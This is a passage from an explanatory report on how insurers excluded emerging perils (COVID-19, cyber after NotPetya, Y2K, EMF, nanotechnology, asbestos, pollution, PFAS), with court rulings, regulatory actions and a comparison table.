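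Appeal courts nevertheless ruled for insurers in almost every case. Law360's *COVID-19 Map* lists rulings for insurers in nine federal circuits, and then in the supreme courts of Massachusetts and Iowa. The highest courts of New Jersey and California also ruled for insurers in 2024.

The exclusion still mattered because it gave judges a simpler reason to dismiss a claim. In *Wilson v. Hartford*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case on the virus exclusion alone, without deciding whether there was physical loss, according to K&L Gates' *COVID-19 Insurance Coverage Developments* (2021).

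The value of a virus exclusion was clearest in North Carolina. In December 2024, the state's supreme court ruled that restaurants forced to close had suffered a direct physical loss, and that their insurer, Cincinnati, had to cover it because its policies had no virus exclusion. On the same day, the court accepted that the clothing retailer Cato had alleged a physical loss, but rejected its claim solely because its policy excluded contamination by viruses.

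When a state's highest court decides what "physical loss" means, the decision applies to every silent policy in the state that uses the phrase, so insurers without the exclusion had accumulated a legal risk as well as a medical one. They were fortunate that most state courts agreed with them. By the time North Carolina's court disagreed, many claims there had already failed, and in June 2025 a federal judge refused to reopen a hotel and restaurant owner's case that had ended in 2021, according to Law360's *Mealey's Emerging Insurance Disputes* (2025).

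Neither defense helps an insurer much if it has expressly sold disease cover. Mandarin Oriental had lost some of its cover after SARS, but in 2020 its American policies listed disease within five miles of its hotels as an insured risk. In 2024, a court allowed its claim to proceed. The company put its losses at more than $220 million.

### The British test case

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat customers, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. It chose 21 sample wordings from eight insurers and estimated that the result could affect about 370,000 policyholders. The Supreme Court ruled largely in the policyholders' favor on January 15, 2021.

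The disputed clauses did not require physical damage, so the main issue was causation. The insurers argued that even if a pub was covered for disease within 25 miles, local cases had made no difference to its losses, because the government would have closed every pub in the country even if nobody in that area had been ill.

The court rejected this argument with an analogy. If 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, each of them is a cause of the fall even though no one person's effort was necessary. In the same way, every case of COVID-19 that existed when the government acted was a cause of the national restrictions, so a pub had to show only that there had been at least one case within its radius by then.

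The court also limited how far insurers could reduce payments to reflect falling trade. Suppose a pub usually took £10,000 a week, but its takings had fallen to £6,000 by the time it closed because customers were frightened. The insurers would have treated £6,000 as its normal income. Under the ruling, they should generally use £10,000, because the same pandemic had caused the earlier fall.

Most businesses had only standard damage-based cover and gained nothing from the ruling. British insurers lost where American ones won mainly because they had sold disease and closure cover that did not depend on damage. A virus exclusion like ISO's would have contradicted those clauses, so an insurer would have had to remove them and explain why to its customers.

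The ruling left many questions about how much insurers owed. Stewarts' *The Policyholder Review* (2026), from a law firm that acts for policyholders, describes a claim by a group that owned racecourses, greyhound tracks and hotels. Its policy paid up to £2.5 million for any one loss. The group argued that each of its companies had a separate limit, which would raise the maximum for ten companies to £25 million. Insurers settled seven such lawsuits in 2025, according to Stewarts' *Covid-19 business interruption insurance claims continue to rise*. Time limits on bringing new claims began to matter in early 2026.

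### Proposed backstops and the cover available since

The federal terrorism program was the obvious model for a pandemic backstop. Roberts (2020), in *Who will pay for the pandemic?*, quoted a Chicago lawyer who expected Congress to create something similar. Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced a bill in May 2020 under which the government would have paid 95% of insurers' pandemic losses above a deductible, up to $750 billion a year. Congress passed neither that bill nor the version she introduced in 2021.

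Many American insurers opposed the bill because they did not want even a small share of the risk. Their trade associations proposed that the government bear all of it, with insurers only helping to run the program. The Geneva Association (2021) outlined four kinds of government scheme, from direct insurance to payments arranged after the event. Lloyd's considered a vehicle called Recover Re, which would have sold cover for recovery from COVID-19 and later pandemics.

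Insurers needed less government help than in 2002, when state laws had kept them exposed to some terrorism losses, because they could exclude disease from most business property policies. Banks had demanded that borrowers carry terrorism cover, but they do not seem to have demanded pandemic cover. Governments had also shown that they would pay businesses directly. The US government lent small companies about $800 billion and later forgave most of it.

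Britain created temporary schemes for industries that could not work without insurance. From 2020, the government compensated film and television producers if COVID-19 halted a production. In September 2021, it began reinsuring live events against cancellation caused by new restrictions. Both schemes closed in 2022.

Little of the lost cover appears to have returned by 2026. Disease exclusions remain common in property policies and reinsurance treaties, and the business interruption claims still in court concern policies sold before insurers added the exclusions. Some specialist insurers restore disease cover for event organizers for an extra premium, usually with a low limit. British property insurers that still offer disease extensions tend to cover only listed illnesses, such as Legionnaires' disease, and to require an outbreak at the customer's own premises. Insurers can price that risk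 much as they price kitchen fires, because an outbreak at one hotel rarely closes another.

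## Cyber losses: early wordings, late adoption

Cyber exclusions took almost two decades to get from published clauses into most property reinsurance treaties, compared with about nine months for disease exclusions in 2020. London insurers had clauses for computer viruses and hacking by 2003, but many property and liability policies still did not mention either in 2017, when one piece of malware cost insurers about $3 billion.

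Cyber losses can result from accidents, such as a software error that shuts down a factory, or from attacks, such as a hacker's theft of customer records.

### What the first clauses removed

London property insurers began using two clauses, NMA2914 and NMA2915, in January 2001, according to *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a guide by the insurance broker BMS. Both excluded losses caused by computer viruses but restored cover for fire and explosion. Premier Group's *Standard Schedule of Endorsements* (2020), a set of clauses for Canadian property policies, includes the full text of NMA2915, which excludes the loss or corruption of electronic data from any cause and the resulting loss of use and expense.

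Suppose the heater company's property policy contained NMA2915. If a virus erased its design files and stopped production for two weeks, the insurer would pay for neither the files nor the lost income, but it would pay for fire damage if the virus made an oven overheat and start a fire. If an ordinary fire destroyed a server, the insurer would pay for blank storage and for copying the files from a backup, but not for recreating files that had no backup. NMA2914 provided broader cover for data, with the insurer paying up to a set amount to restore it from almost any source.

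Marine insurers got their own clause in November 2003, the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause* (CL380), which excluded any loss from using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". It had no exception for fire or explosion, so an insurer would not have to pay if a hacker blew up an oil terminal. In policies that covered war, it kept cover for losses involving a computer in a weapon's guidance or firing system. Without that exception, an insurer could have refused to pay for a ship hit by a guided missile. The clause seems to be about deliberate attacks, but BMS reports that the market was still arguing in 2020 about whether it also excluded accidents.

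In the United States, ISO wrote its data exclusions into the standard forms, so insurers didn't have to attach an endorsement. Its 2001 liability form defined tangible property to exclude electronic data, so losing a customer's data no longer counted as property damage. The 2004 edition excluded claims arising from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data, and the 2013 edition made an exception for bodily injury. ISO's property form made data a separate item of cover, normally limited to $2,500 a year unless the customer bought more. Some insurers restored part of the liability cover. Under a policy in the records of the City of Everett, in Washington State, lost data counts as property damage if the loss results from physical injury to tangible property.

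Most American liability policies probably had the data exclusion within a few years, because it was in the form insurers already used. This withdrawal was anticipatory but narrow. If a hacker overrode a machine's controls and the machine set fire to a neighbor's building, the standard liability policy would generally still pay.

### Why most policies stayed silent

The early property clauses dealt mainly with data and viruses, but a hacker can destroy machinery without corrupting data or using a virus. Someone with a stolen password could run a pump so fast that it broke apart, and NMA2915 would arguably not apply. BMS describes an attack on a German steel mill in which intruders took over the control systems, staff lost control of a blast furnace, and the plant suffered massive damage.

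Insurers also used the clauses unevenly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' solvency, interviewed insurers, reinsurers and brokers between October 2015 and June 2016. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), a letter to insurers' chief executives, reported that almost everyone accepted that silent cyber cover could produce large losses, but that most firms had no robust way of measuring them. Exclusions were not widespread in property insurance or reinsurance treaties, and liability insurers used few effective ones. Aviation underwriters had none and argued that the risk was zero or minimal, which the PRA found "concerning".

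The LMA later gave a more reassuring account of Lloyd's. Its review found cyber exclusions in most classes that covered physical damage, but few in liability classes, according to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA report finds widespread use of cyber exclusions in many classes* (2018). Fewer than 3% of the conventional contracts that Lloyd's insurers wrote in 2017 expressly included cyber risks.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The PRA was describing the whole British market, while Lloyd's insurers write a lot of marine and energy business, where CL380 was routine. An exclusion could also be common in a class of business and still leave insurers exposed to a fire or explosion caused by a hacker, because the property clauses restored cover for both.

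### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, attackers spread malware called NotPetya through an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. The malware copied itself across each company's internal network, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. It scrambled files and left no practical way to recover them. A multinational could lose computers all over the world because one office in Ukraine had installed the update.

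BMS reports that the attack brought the shipping company Maersk to a standstill within seven minutes and that Maersk lost almost all its data, including backups. It says the attack affected around 2,000 companies. Jon Bateman, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the attack to the Russian government and describes about $10 billion of losses at hundreds of organizations in dozens of countries.

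Earlier cyber events had cost insurers little. Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 report from its unit that estimates catastrophe losses, lists a dozen events since 1999 that each caused at least $500 million of economic damage. Only two led to meaningful insured losses, both in 2017. The first, the WannaCry malware, caused about $4 billion of damage in May but cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million. NotPetya cost them more than $3 billion, largely because it hit big companies whose property policies covered lost income.

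Verisk attributes about 85% of the insured loss to property policies that were not written for cyber. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* cites another estimate from the same unit, with a total of just under $3.3 billion and about 90% of it silent. On either estimate, insurers paid at least $2.5 billion under policies meant for other perils. The Artemis figures divide the loss as follows:

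| Source of the loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, a drug company: policies not written for cyber | $1.75bn |
| Merck: cyber policy | $250m |
| Three other companies with losses above $100m each | About $1bn |
| All other companies | About $300m |

NotPetya therefore hit many companies, but most of the insured loss came from a few very large policies. Verisk attributed more than 80% of it to two companies. Without them, the insured loss would have been similar to that from a severe hailstorm in one US state. Insurers learned that one piece of malware could hit policyholders in many countries at once, but they had not yet seen the cost of an attack that left most of them with large claims.

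Some of the "silent" cover was in fact explicit. The food company Mondelez had a property policy from Zurich that expressly covered damage to data and software from malicious code. An expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Lessons for the Insurance Industry Continue Three Years After NotPetya* (2020) called this kind of clause a "half-baked cyber coverage grant". The insurers had agreed to cover some cyber damage without planning for an attack on the scale of NotPetya.

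Some insurers, including Merck's and Zurich, refused to pay on the grounds that NotPetya was an act of war. A New Jersey appeal court rejected that argument in Merck's case in 2023. CPB Law's *War exclusions and cyber risks* explains that the judges relied on the context and history of war exclusions, and declined to say which cyberattacks such an exclusion might apply to. An insurer that wanted to exclude state-sponsored attacks would have to do so explicitly.

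### The regulator's head start

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its findings on November 14, 2016, seven months before NotPetya. The same day, it proposed new expectations for insurers in *Consultation Paper CP39/16* (2016), which expressed "significant concerns" about silent cyber losses. The consultation closed in February 2017. The final policy, SS4/17, came out on July 5, eight days after the attack, but NotPetya cannot have prompted it, because the PRA described the changes since the proposal as immaterial.

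In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (SS4/17, 2017), the Prudential Regulation Authority told insurers to measure their silent exposure and reduce any part they had not intended, but did not require them to exclude anything. They could charge for cyber cover and grant it expressly, limit it, or exclude it. They could also provide it free, but only if the board confirmed that someone had assessed the possible losses. Insurers also had to test themselves against events as rare as one in 200 years, adding up losses across different products.

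Insurers made less progress than the PRA wanted, despite its new expectations and the recent loss. The PRA surveyed them in May 2018, almost a year after NotPetya, and Sweeney (2019) reported the results in another letter to chief executives, *Cyber underwriting risk*. Insurers' estimates of their silent exposure in property, marine and aviation policies ranged from zero to the full policy limits. Some thought a cyber event could cost as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. Most were confident that their reinsurance would cover a large silent loss, though not all of them could provide evidence for this.

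The insurers blamed challenging market conditions, a lack of data and pressure from brokers, who negotiate on behalf of customers. They were in much the same position as the hypothetical insurer that stood to lose $6 million a year in profit if it alone excluded a peril. NotPetya had also cost the industry only about a tenth as much as September 11, so competitors still had plenty of capital to take on any customer who objected to an exclusion.

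The PRA told insurers to produce action plans by mid-2019. That June, the International Underwriting Association published two model exclusions developed in response to the PRA's concerns, according to Insurance Journal.

### Affirm or exclude

Lloyd's then set a deadline for every policy to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. Dunn (2019) announced the requirement in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (bulletin Y5258, July 4, 2019).

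The first phase applied to policies starting on or after January 1, 2020, in 19 classes that insure customers' own property, including oil rigs, power stations, cargo, fine art, yachts and livestock. Liability insurance and reinsurance treaties would follow in two more phases during 2020 and 2021. The rule covered accidents as well as attacks, so an insurer couldn't comply by excluding losses from hacking and saying nothing about software errors.

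Some silent policies would outlast the deadline by almost two years. Many Lloyd's insurers let outside firms sell policies for them under yearly agreements, and those firms did not have to change the policy wording until the agreement renewed. A firm whose agreement began on December 1, 2019, could sell a silent one-year policy as late as November 30, 2020, and that policy would run until November 2021. Where local law prevented a change of wording, the insurer had to count the policy as covering cyber losses when it measured its exposure.

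In liability insurance, the choice was sometimes less meaningful. Policies for company directors and officers pay for wrongful acts, such as misleading shareholders, whether or not a computer was involved. Lloyd's acknowledged this in its guidance, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021).

The first model clauses written for the new rule appeared seven weeks before the deadline, in Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019). Property insurers could choose between LMA5400 and the harsher LMA5401. Both exclude losses from attacks and from accidents, but LMA5400 writes back fire and explosion if an accident caused them. On BMS's reading, the new clauses compare with the older one as follows:

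| Loss at a factory | NMA2915 (2001) | LMA5400 (2019) | LMA5401 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware erases data and halts production | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Malware causes an explosion | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| A software error starts a fire | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| An ordinary fire destroys a server, and the owner copies the data from backups | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

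Lloyd's had asked for clarity, but many property customers lost cover. The most serious gap was for cyberattacks that caused a fire or explosion, because few cyber policies at the time paid for physical damage. Some insurers began selling separate write-back policies, but BMS warned that these usually excluded accidents and lost data. They also paid only after the property insurer had rejected the claim.

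The choice has since spread to almost every kind of policy. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists clauses for classes from crop insurance to aviation war and sorts them into four groups, ranging from full cover to full exclusion.

### Loss or supervision

The standard wording dates from 2001, and the major loss occurred in June 2017. If renewals were spread evenly over the year, most Lloyd's property policies had to address cyber explicitly by about mid-2020. This order fits a loss-driven withdrawal, but the evidence that the loss caused the withdrawal is weak.

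Supervision explains more of what happened than NotPetya does. The PRA identified the problem and proposed its remedy before the attack. The Lloyd's bulletin cites the PRA's letter of January 2019 and does not mention NotPetya. The bulletin also applied to fine art, yachts and livestock, which had contributed little or nothing to the NotPetya loss. An underwriter reacting to Merck's claim would have started with large companies' property policies.

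Unlike with terrorism and disease, reinsurers did not lead the change for cyber. Lloyd's dealt with property policies first and left reinsurance treaties for a later phase. This reversed the order expected for a peril spread thinly across many policies, because the pressure came from the regulator rather than from reinsurers.

US insurers offer a rough comparison, because they faced the same attack without a similar deadline. More than four years after NotPetya, the rating agency AM Best estimated that US property insurers could still lose $12.5 billion to silent cyber claims. Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021) reports that in AM Best's stress test, a loss of that size would lower the capital rating of 18 out of 579 insurers by at least one level. The estimate does not measure how many policies were silent, and some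 of the exposure may have come from exclusions that might fail in court. But it suggests that the losses from NotPetya alone had not ended silent cover.

When Premier Group revised its Canadian clauses in April 2020, it included a disease exclusion that the LMA had published only weeks earlier. The cyber clause on the same list was still NMA2915, which was 19 years old.

NotPetya probably made the Lloyd's mandate easier to accept. Before June 2017, an underwriter could point out that the ILOVEYOU virus had caused $15 billion of damage in 2000 but cost insurers almost nothing. That argument no longer held after NotPetya. But a year of experience with the loss had not persuaded insurers to act on their own, and Lloyd's might well have reached the same decision without it, though perhaps more slowly. Supervision was the main cause of the withdrawal, although the loss drove its timing.

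### The standalone market

While general insurers were deciding what to exclude, specialists built a separate market for cyber cover, starting with stolen personal data. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data, and customers who received the notices began to sue. Insurers responded with policies that paid the legal costs, and later added cover for ransomware, lost income and regulatory investigations.

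Worldwide cyber premiums were about $8 billion in 2020, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*. They had nearly doubled to just under $15 billion by 2025, according to Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026). Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027.

Munich Re expects the market to reach about $28 billion by 2030. Reaching that from Swiss Re's figure for 2026 would take growth of about 14% a year, but Swiss Re projects only 4% for 2027. Prices have been falling for several years, so Munich Re's forecast depends on insurers finding many new customers.

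In the United States, cyber insurance premiums fell by 7% in 2024, to $9.14 billion, while the number of claims rose by almost 40%, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. Most American cyber policies provide very little cover. Endorsements to other policies made up 55% of these policies but brought in 4% of the premiums. Primary cyber policies made up 42% and brought in 65%, so the average primary policy cost more than 20 times as much as the average endorsement.

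Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports, from AM Best's figures, that claims amounted to 53% of US cyber premiums in 2025, the highest share since the ransomware surge of the pandemic years. Prices nevertheless fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. Insurers are still competing for cyber business, which suggests that they do not regard the peril as uninsurable.

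Modeling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggests that one malware attack could still cost insurers as much as a full year of global cyber premiums, according to Insurance Business. But insurers now charge for this accumulation risk, limit what each policy pays, and can buy reinsurance specifically for it. In January 2026, one buyer arranged $1 billion of such cover, the largest amount yet.

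They also exclude some of the worst cases. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers that standalone cyber policies starting on or after March 31, 2023, had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself.

### Whether cyber insurance made anyone safer

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them, much as fire insurers do for customers who install sprinklers.

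In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this never happened, and they expect AI liability insurance to disappoint in the same way. Companies hid many incidents and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were of little use in predicting new ones. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving it switched off for some old accounts. Most insurers eventually based prices on a customer's revenue and industry, which gave the customer little reason to spend more on security. The surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

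Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even crude pricing discourages risk somewhat, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the research predates that job.

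Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case about the market's first two decades. The Washington think tank CSIS agrees in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. But it also says underwriters decided what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, because Congress passed only narrow laws. Insurers may have made certain precautions standard without being able to tell whether customers had installed them properly.

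Trout also cites the market's profitability as evidence that insurers price the risk well overall. But insurers can make money by raising prices, lowering limits and excluding the worst attacks, even if their customers are no more secure. Some have made it harder for customers to learn from an attack. Trout concedes that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of what went wrong could help someone sue.

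## Other perils that test the comparison

Nuclear hazard, terrorism, disease and cyber are well documented because each produced a very large loss or a very large exclusion, so conclusions drawn from those four alone may mislead. If insurers often exclude perils that turn out to be harmless, the four cases make early exclusion look rarer and wiser than it is. If insurers often publish an exclusion wording and then ignore it, a new exclusion is weaker evidence of withdrawal.

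### The year 2000 date problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat January 1, 2000 as a date in 1900. James (2025), in *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, recalls forecasts of $1 trillion in claims, legal costs and other expenses, at a time when the US property and casualty industry was worth less than $400 billion.

ISO wrote its exclusions in 1997. The product liability version, *Exclusion* (1997), removed cover for injury or damage caused by a computer, chip or program's "inability to correctly recognize, process, distinguish, interpret or accept the year 2000". It also excluded harm from botched attempts to fix the problem. If the heater company had sold heaters with a timer chip that failed when the year 2000 began and started fires, an insurer using this form would have paid nothing.

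Kowatch explains in *ISO Form & Endorsement Changes* that ISO issued write-backs at the same time. One restored liability cover for listed products. Insurers set their own premiums for it because ISO had no statistics from which to suggest one. Another covered up to $25,000 a year in lost income, even without physical damage. Many states approved the liability and property forms for policies starting on or after April 1, 1998.

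Regulators were less accommodating than they would be after September 11. The Texas Department of Insurance refused to let insurers attach the liability exclusion to every policy (*Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0060-98*, 1998). For shops, hotels, churches and schools, insurers had to justify it for a narrow class of business or for the individual customer. Missouri discouraged the exclusions and said it did not know whether insurers would adopt them (Schulte, 1999, *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements*).

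GAO's *State Insurance Regulators Face Challenges in Determining Industry Readiness* (1999) found that many insurers were adding Year 2000 exclusions, particularly to commercial liability policies, though nobody seems to have counted how many did. Some refused because adding an exclusion might suggest that their older policies had covered the problem. One insurer told GAO it had lost accounts to a competitor that left the exclusion off.

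The property exclusion probably spread further, because ISO made it mandatory for insurers using its program. In states that approved it with effect from April 1998, an insurer following ISO's rules would have had it on every annual policy by the end of March 1999. ISO presented it as a restatement of what property policies already excluded, much as it later did with its virus exclusion.

Reinsurers do not seem to have forced insurers to exclude year 2000 losses. According to CMS's *Issues for Reinsurers*, most reinsurers were not planning to exclude these losses themselves, because they were competing for business in a soft market. Insurers had a deadline to act, since an annual policy sold in the spring of 1999 would still be in force when the date changed. An insurer worried about terrorism in 1998 could put off a decision for another year. Insurers also argued that a failure everyone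 had seen coming was not an accident, so they thought they were giving up little by excluding it.

Eugene Anderson, a lawyer for policyholders, objected in Business Insurance's *ISO Giving Insurers Options for Covering Year 2000 Risks* (1997) that it was odd for "takers of risk" to respond to a new problem by excluding it. He added that customers could not rely on the liability policies they had held when they installed their computers, because only policies in force around January 1, 2000, would apply.

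Very little damage followed. Standard & Poor's reported very few claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000). The rating agency's only real concern was that companies would try to recover some of the roughly $200 billion they had spent on repairs. Property policies often contained a "sue and labor" clause, which reimburses a customer for the cost of preventing an insured loss. *Clause proving a battleground* (Souter, 1999) reported that Xerox, which expected to spend $183 million on repairs, had sued its insurers under such a clause. GTE had also sued, and the Port of Seattle had filed a claim. Courts later rejected the claims by GTE and the port.

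A few insurers sold affirmative cover, but priced it so that they took on little risk. James recalls that Fidelity paid $75 million for a $100 million policy, so the insurer could lose at most $25 million. AIG started selling such policies in early 1997 and stopped in 1998. An AIG executive complained that the buyers were now "desperate people" rather than companies planning ahead.

### Electromagnetic fields and nanotechnology

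Some people fear that long exposure to power lines, phones and wireless networks causes illness, although researchers have not established that everyday exposure does. *Lloyd's Won't Discuss Their New EMF Exclusion Clause* (2015), from the campaign blog Mieux Prévenir, quotes a Lloyd's underwriter's exclusion that removed liability cover for claims arising from electromagnetic fields, radio waves or noise.

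In February 2015, the underwriting firm CFC told a customer who had asked about the exclusion that it was "applied across the market as standard", according to Parents for a Safe School (2015). This is one firm's description of its competitors, repeated by campaigners, and it does not show when insurers first used the exclusion, which may be much older than 2015.

There is no sign of a major insured loss from electromagnetic fields, but even a harmless technology can attract lawsuits, and liability insurers normally pay to defend their customers. People in New York sued Hammond, a maker of electrical transformers, over such fields. Rudd (2025) reports in *Policy Wording Matters* that a federal appeal court upheld an exclusion for "any form of radiation", even though the claim did not involve radioactive material. An exclusion can therefore cost a customer money even if the feared harm never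 occurs.

Nanotechnology, the use of extremely small particles and structures, prompted a similar exclusion that hardly spread. In September 2008, Continental Western, a group of four US insurers, announced it would no longer cover injury or damage from "nanotubes or nanotechnology in any form". The exclusion applied to policies starting on or after November 15, and InsureReinsure reported that the group planned to add it to policies ranging from general liability to business cars and garages.

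*Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that an insurer planned the exclusion to avoid "unknown and unknowable risks". The insurer worried that carbon nanotubes, which resemble asbestos fibers, might cause similar diseases. Lloyd's made the same comparison in a report on nanotechnology, but advised insurers to monitor the field closely. It also noted that nanoparticles were already in consumer products, so a complete exclusion could affect customers who did not know they were using the technology.

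Technology Law Source's *First Commercial Insurance Exclusion for Nanotechnology* (2008) says that Continental Western took its documents off its website the day the trade press reported them. The insurer seems to have kept the exclusion itself, because Vorys' *Nanotechnology Excluded from Insurance* (2008) treated it as in force that December. But Gallozzi and Fischette's *Evolving Insurance Coverage for Nanotechnology Risks* (2016) found that the practice had not become widespread and that ordinary policies still did not mention nanotechnology. There appears to have been no major insured loss, so silent cover has so far cost insurers little.

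### Asbestos

Underwriters had asbestos in mind when they worried about nanotubes and radio waves. Builders and manufacturers used asbestos for decades because it resists heat. People who inhale its fibers can develop cancer or lung disease many years later, so claims kept arising under occurrence policies that insurers had sold long before they understood the danger.

Insurers withdrew asbestos cover only after claims had risen steeply. According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, in a case concerning the parent company of the industrial talc producer Gouverneur Talc, asbestos claims increased dramatically from the 1970s. Insurers still regularly offered occurrence cover for them through 1985, the opinion says, but by 1986 mining and chemical companies generally could not buy it.

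Some of the most exposed customers lost cover earlier. AstenJohnson made asbestos felts for the paper industry. According to an opinion by Judge Stapleton, its 1981 and 1982 liability policies, worth $52 million, had an asbestos-related exclusion. The company and its insurers were still arguing in court in 2009 about which asbestos diseases the exclusion covered.

Excluding asbestos from new policies did not end insurers' liability under old ones, and in some states it increased that liability. Suppose asbestos damaged a worker's lungs from 1976 to 1995, the claim is worth $2 million, and the employer had occurrence cover only through 1985. If a court divides the cost evenly by year, the insurers pay $1 million and the employer pays the rest. But in the talc case, Connecticut's courts ruled that a company need not pay for years in which it could not buy cover. Under that rule, the old insurers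 would owe the full $2 million, partly because the industry had stopped selling the cover. New York's highest court has rejected the rule.

Asbestos had cost insurers about $100 billion by 2022, according to AM Best figures cited by Big “I”. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than September 11 and COVID-19 cost them combined, though they paid it over several decades.

### Pollution

Insurers excluded pollution fairly early, but the exclusion did not work. PLUS (2025), an association for professional liability insurance, explains that courts had treated the results of dumping waste as accidental, because the companies had not meant to hurt their neighbors. In 1970, insurers introduced an endorsement that excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". It became part of the standard liability form in 1973, and most policies contained it until 1986.

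Insurers had therefore excluded gradual pollution years before Congress passed the Superfund law of 1980, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites. But some courts decided that "sudden" in the policy wording could mean unexpected, so a tank that leaked slowly for ten years might still be covered. State courts were divided, though an insurance executive said in PropertyCasualty360's *Evolution of the Environmental Risk Market* (2010) that most of the early exclusions failed in court. An insurer with customers across the country could not rely on the wording.

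ISO's replacement, the absolute pollution exclusion, had no exception for sudden accidents. Cozen O'Connor's *What Is a Pollutant* dates the form to November 1985. In 1984, US property and casualty insurers made the largest operating loss in their history, according to a report in the records of the Alaska Legislature. Claims and expenses in general liability came to $152 for every $100 of premium. Pollution was only one cause of those losses, but insurers were short of capital just as they were losing confidence in the old exclusion.

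Even the absolute pollution exclusion left some cover. *Beware of "Absolutes"* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2018) quotes a 1985 ISO training manual, according to which a customer would still be covered if it installed a tank on someone else's premises and the tank leaked. ISO introduced a broader "total" exclusion in 1988. Its definition of a pollutant included any irritant or contaminant, which led to disputes over accidents that few people would call pollution. When the D.C. Court of Appeals considered whether the exclusion applied to carbon monoxide poisoning, it cited decisions from Ohio, Massachusetts and Illinois, where courts had refused to apply it to carbon monoxide from heaters and ovens.

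Congress, worried about the shortage of cover, ordered a study, GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987). Specialist insurers eventually built a separate market for environmental cover. General insurers began offering claims-made liability policies in 1986 to limit their exposure to slow-developing harm, but *The Tale of a Tail* (1998) describes claims continuing under the older occurrence policies twelve years later.

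### PFAS chemicals

PFAS are long-lasting chemicals used in products such as textiles, cosmetics and firefighting foam, and researchers have linked some of them to cancer. Insurers are excluding PFAS at a later stage than they excluded the year 2000 problem, but at a much earlier stage than they excluded asbestos. Lawsuits are already very large, but insurers' share of the cost is still uncertain.

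Sources differ on the date of ISO's PFAS exclusion. PropertyCasualty360's *Introduction of General Liability PFAS Endorsements* analyzed the text in December 2022, but JD Supra's *Review Your Insurance Policy for PFAS Exclusions* says that ISO published it in June 2023. The earlier article must be closer to the date of the draft. The exclusion applies to injury, property damage, and the cost of testing and cleanup. ISO proposed a version for small businesses from January 1, 2024. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA and IUA Launch Sustainability Data Standard Resource for Insurers* lists two reinsurance clauses published on December 12, 2023.

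An insurance specialist told Claims Journal in September 2024 that all of her firm's clients were starting to see PFAS exclusions on standard policies. She said underwriters had become far stricter when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed adding the chemicals to the Superfund list. Insurers have also added the exclusion to the policies of businesses with no obvious connection to PFAS. WPR describes a graphic design and sign company in Wisconsin whose insurer, Acuity, added it at renewal.

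None of this removes cover from policies that insurers sold decades ago. In June 2023, the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay US water systems at least $10.3 billion, and companies facing similar claims are looking for old insurance. Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK & EMEA* (2026) advises them to find and review their old liability policies. Those from before 1986 may be especially valuable, because they usually lack the absolute pollution exclusion.

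### The perils compared

| Peril | Loss date | Wording date | Adoption date | Who or what forced the change | What replaced the cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hazard, US | None before adoption | 1957 (property), March 1958 (liability) | About September 1958 | Insurance pools and reinsurers | Pools and federal cover |
| Terrorism, US | September 11, 2001 | November 2001 (exact day disputed) | January 1, 2002 (treaties); by 2003 (policies) | Reinsurers | Cover that insurers must offer, with a government backstop |
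| Disease, US property policies | None before adoption | July 2006 | Before 2020, year unknown | Insurers, through ISO | Very little |
| Disease, property treaties | 2020 | March 2020 | January 1, 2021 | Reinsurers | A few write-backs |
| Cyber, Lloyd's property policies | June 2017 | January 2001; stricter clauses in November 2019 | About mid-2020 | Regulator and Lloyd's | Standalone cyber policies |
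| Year 2000 | None | 1997 | Probably by early 1999 for US property; unknown for liability | A fixed deadline | Small write-backs and very expensive policies |
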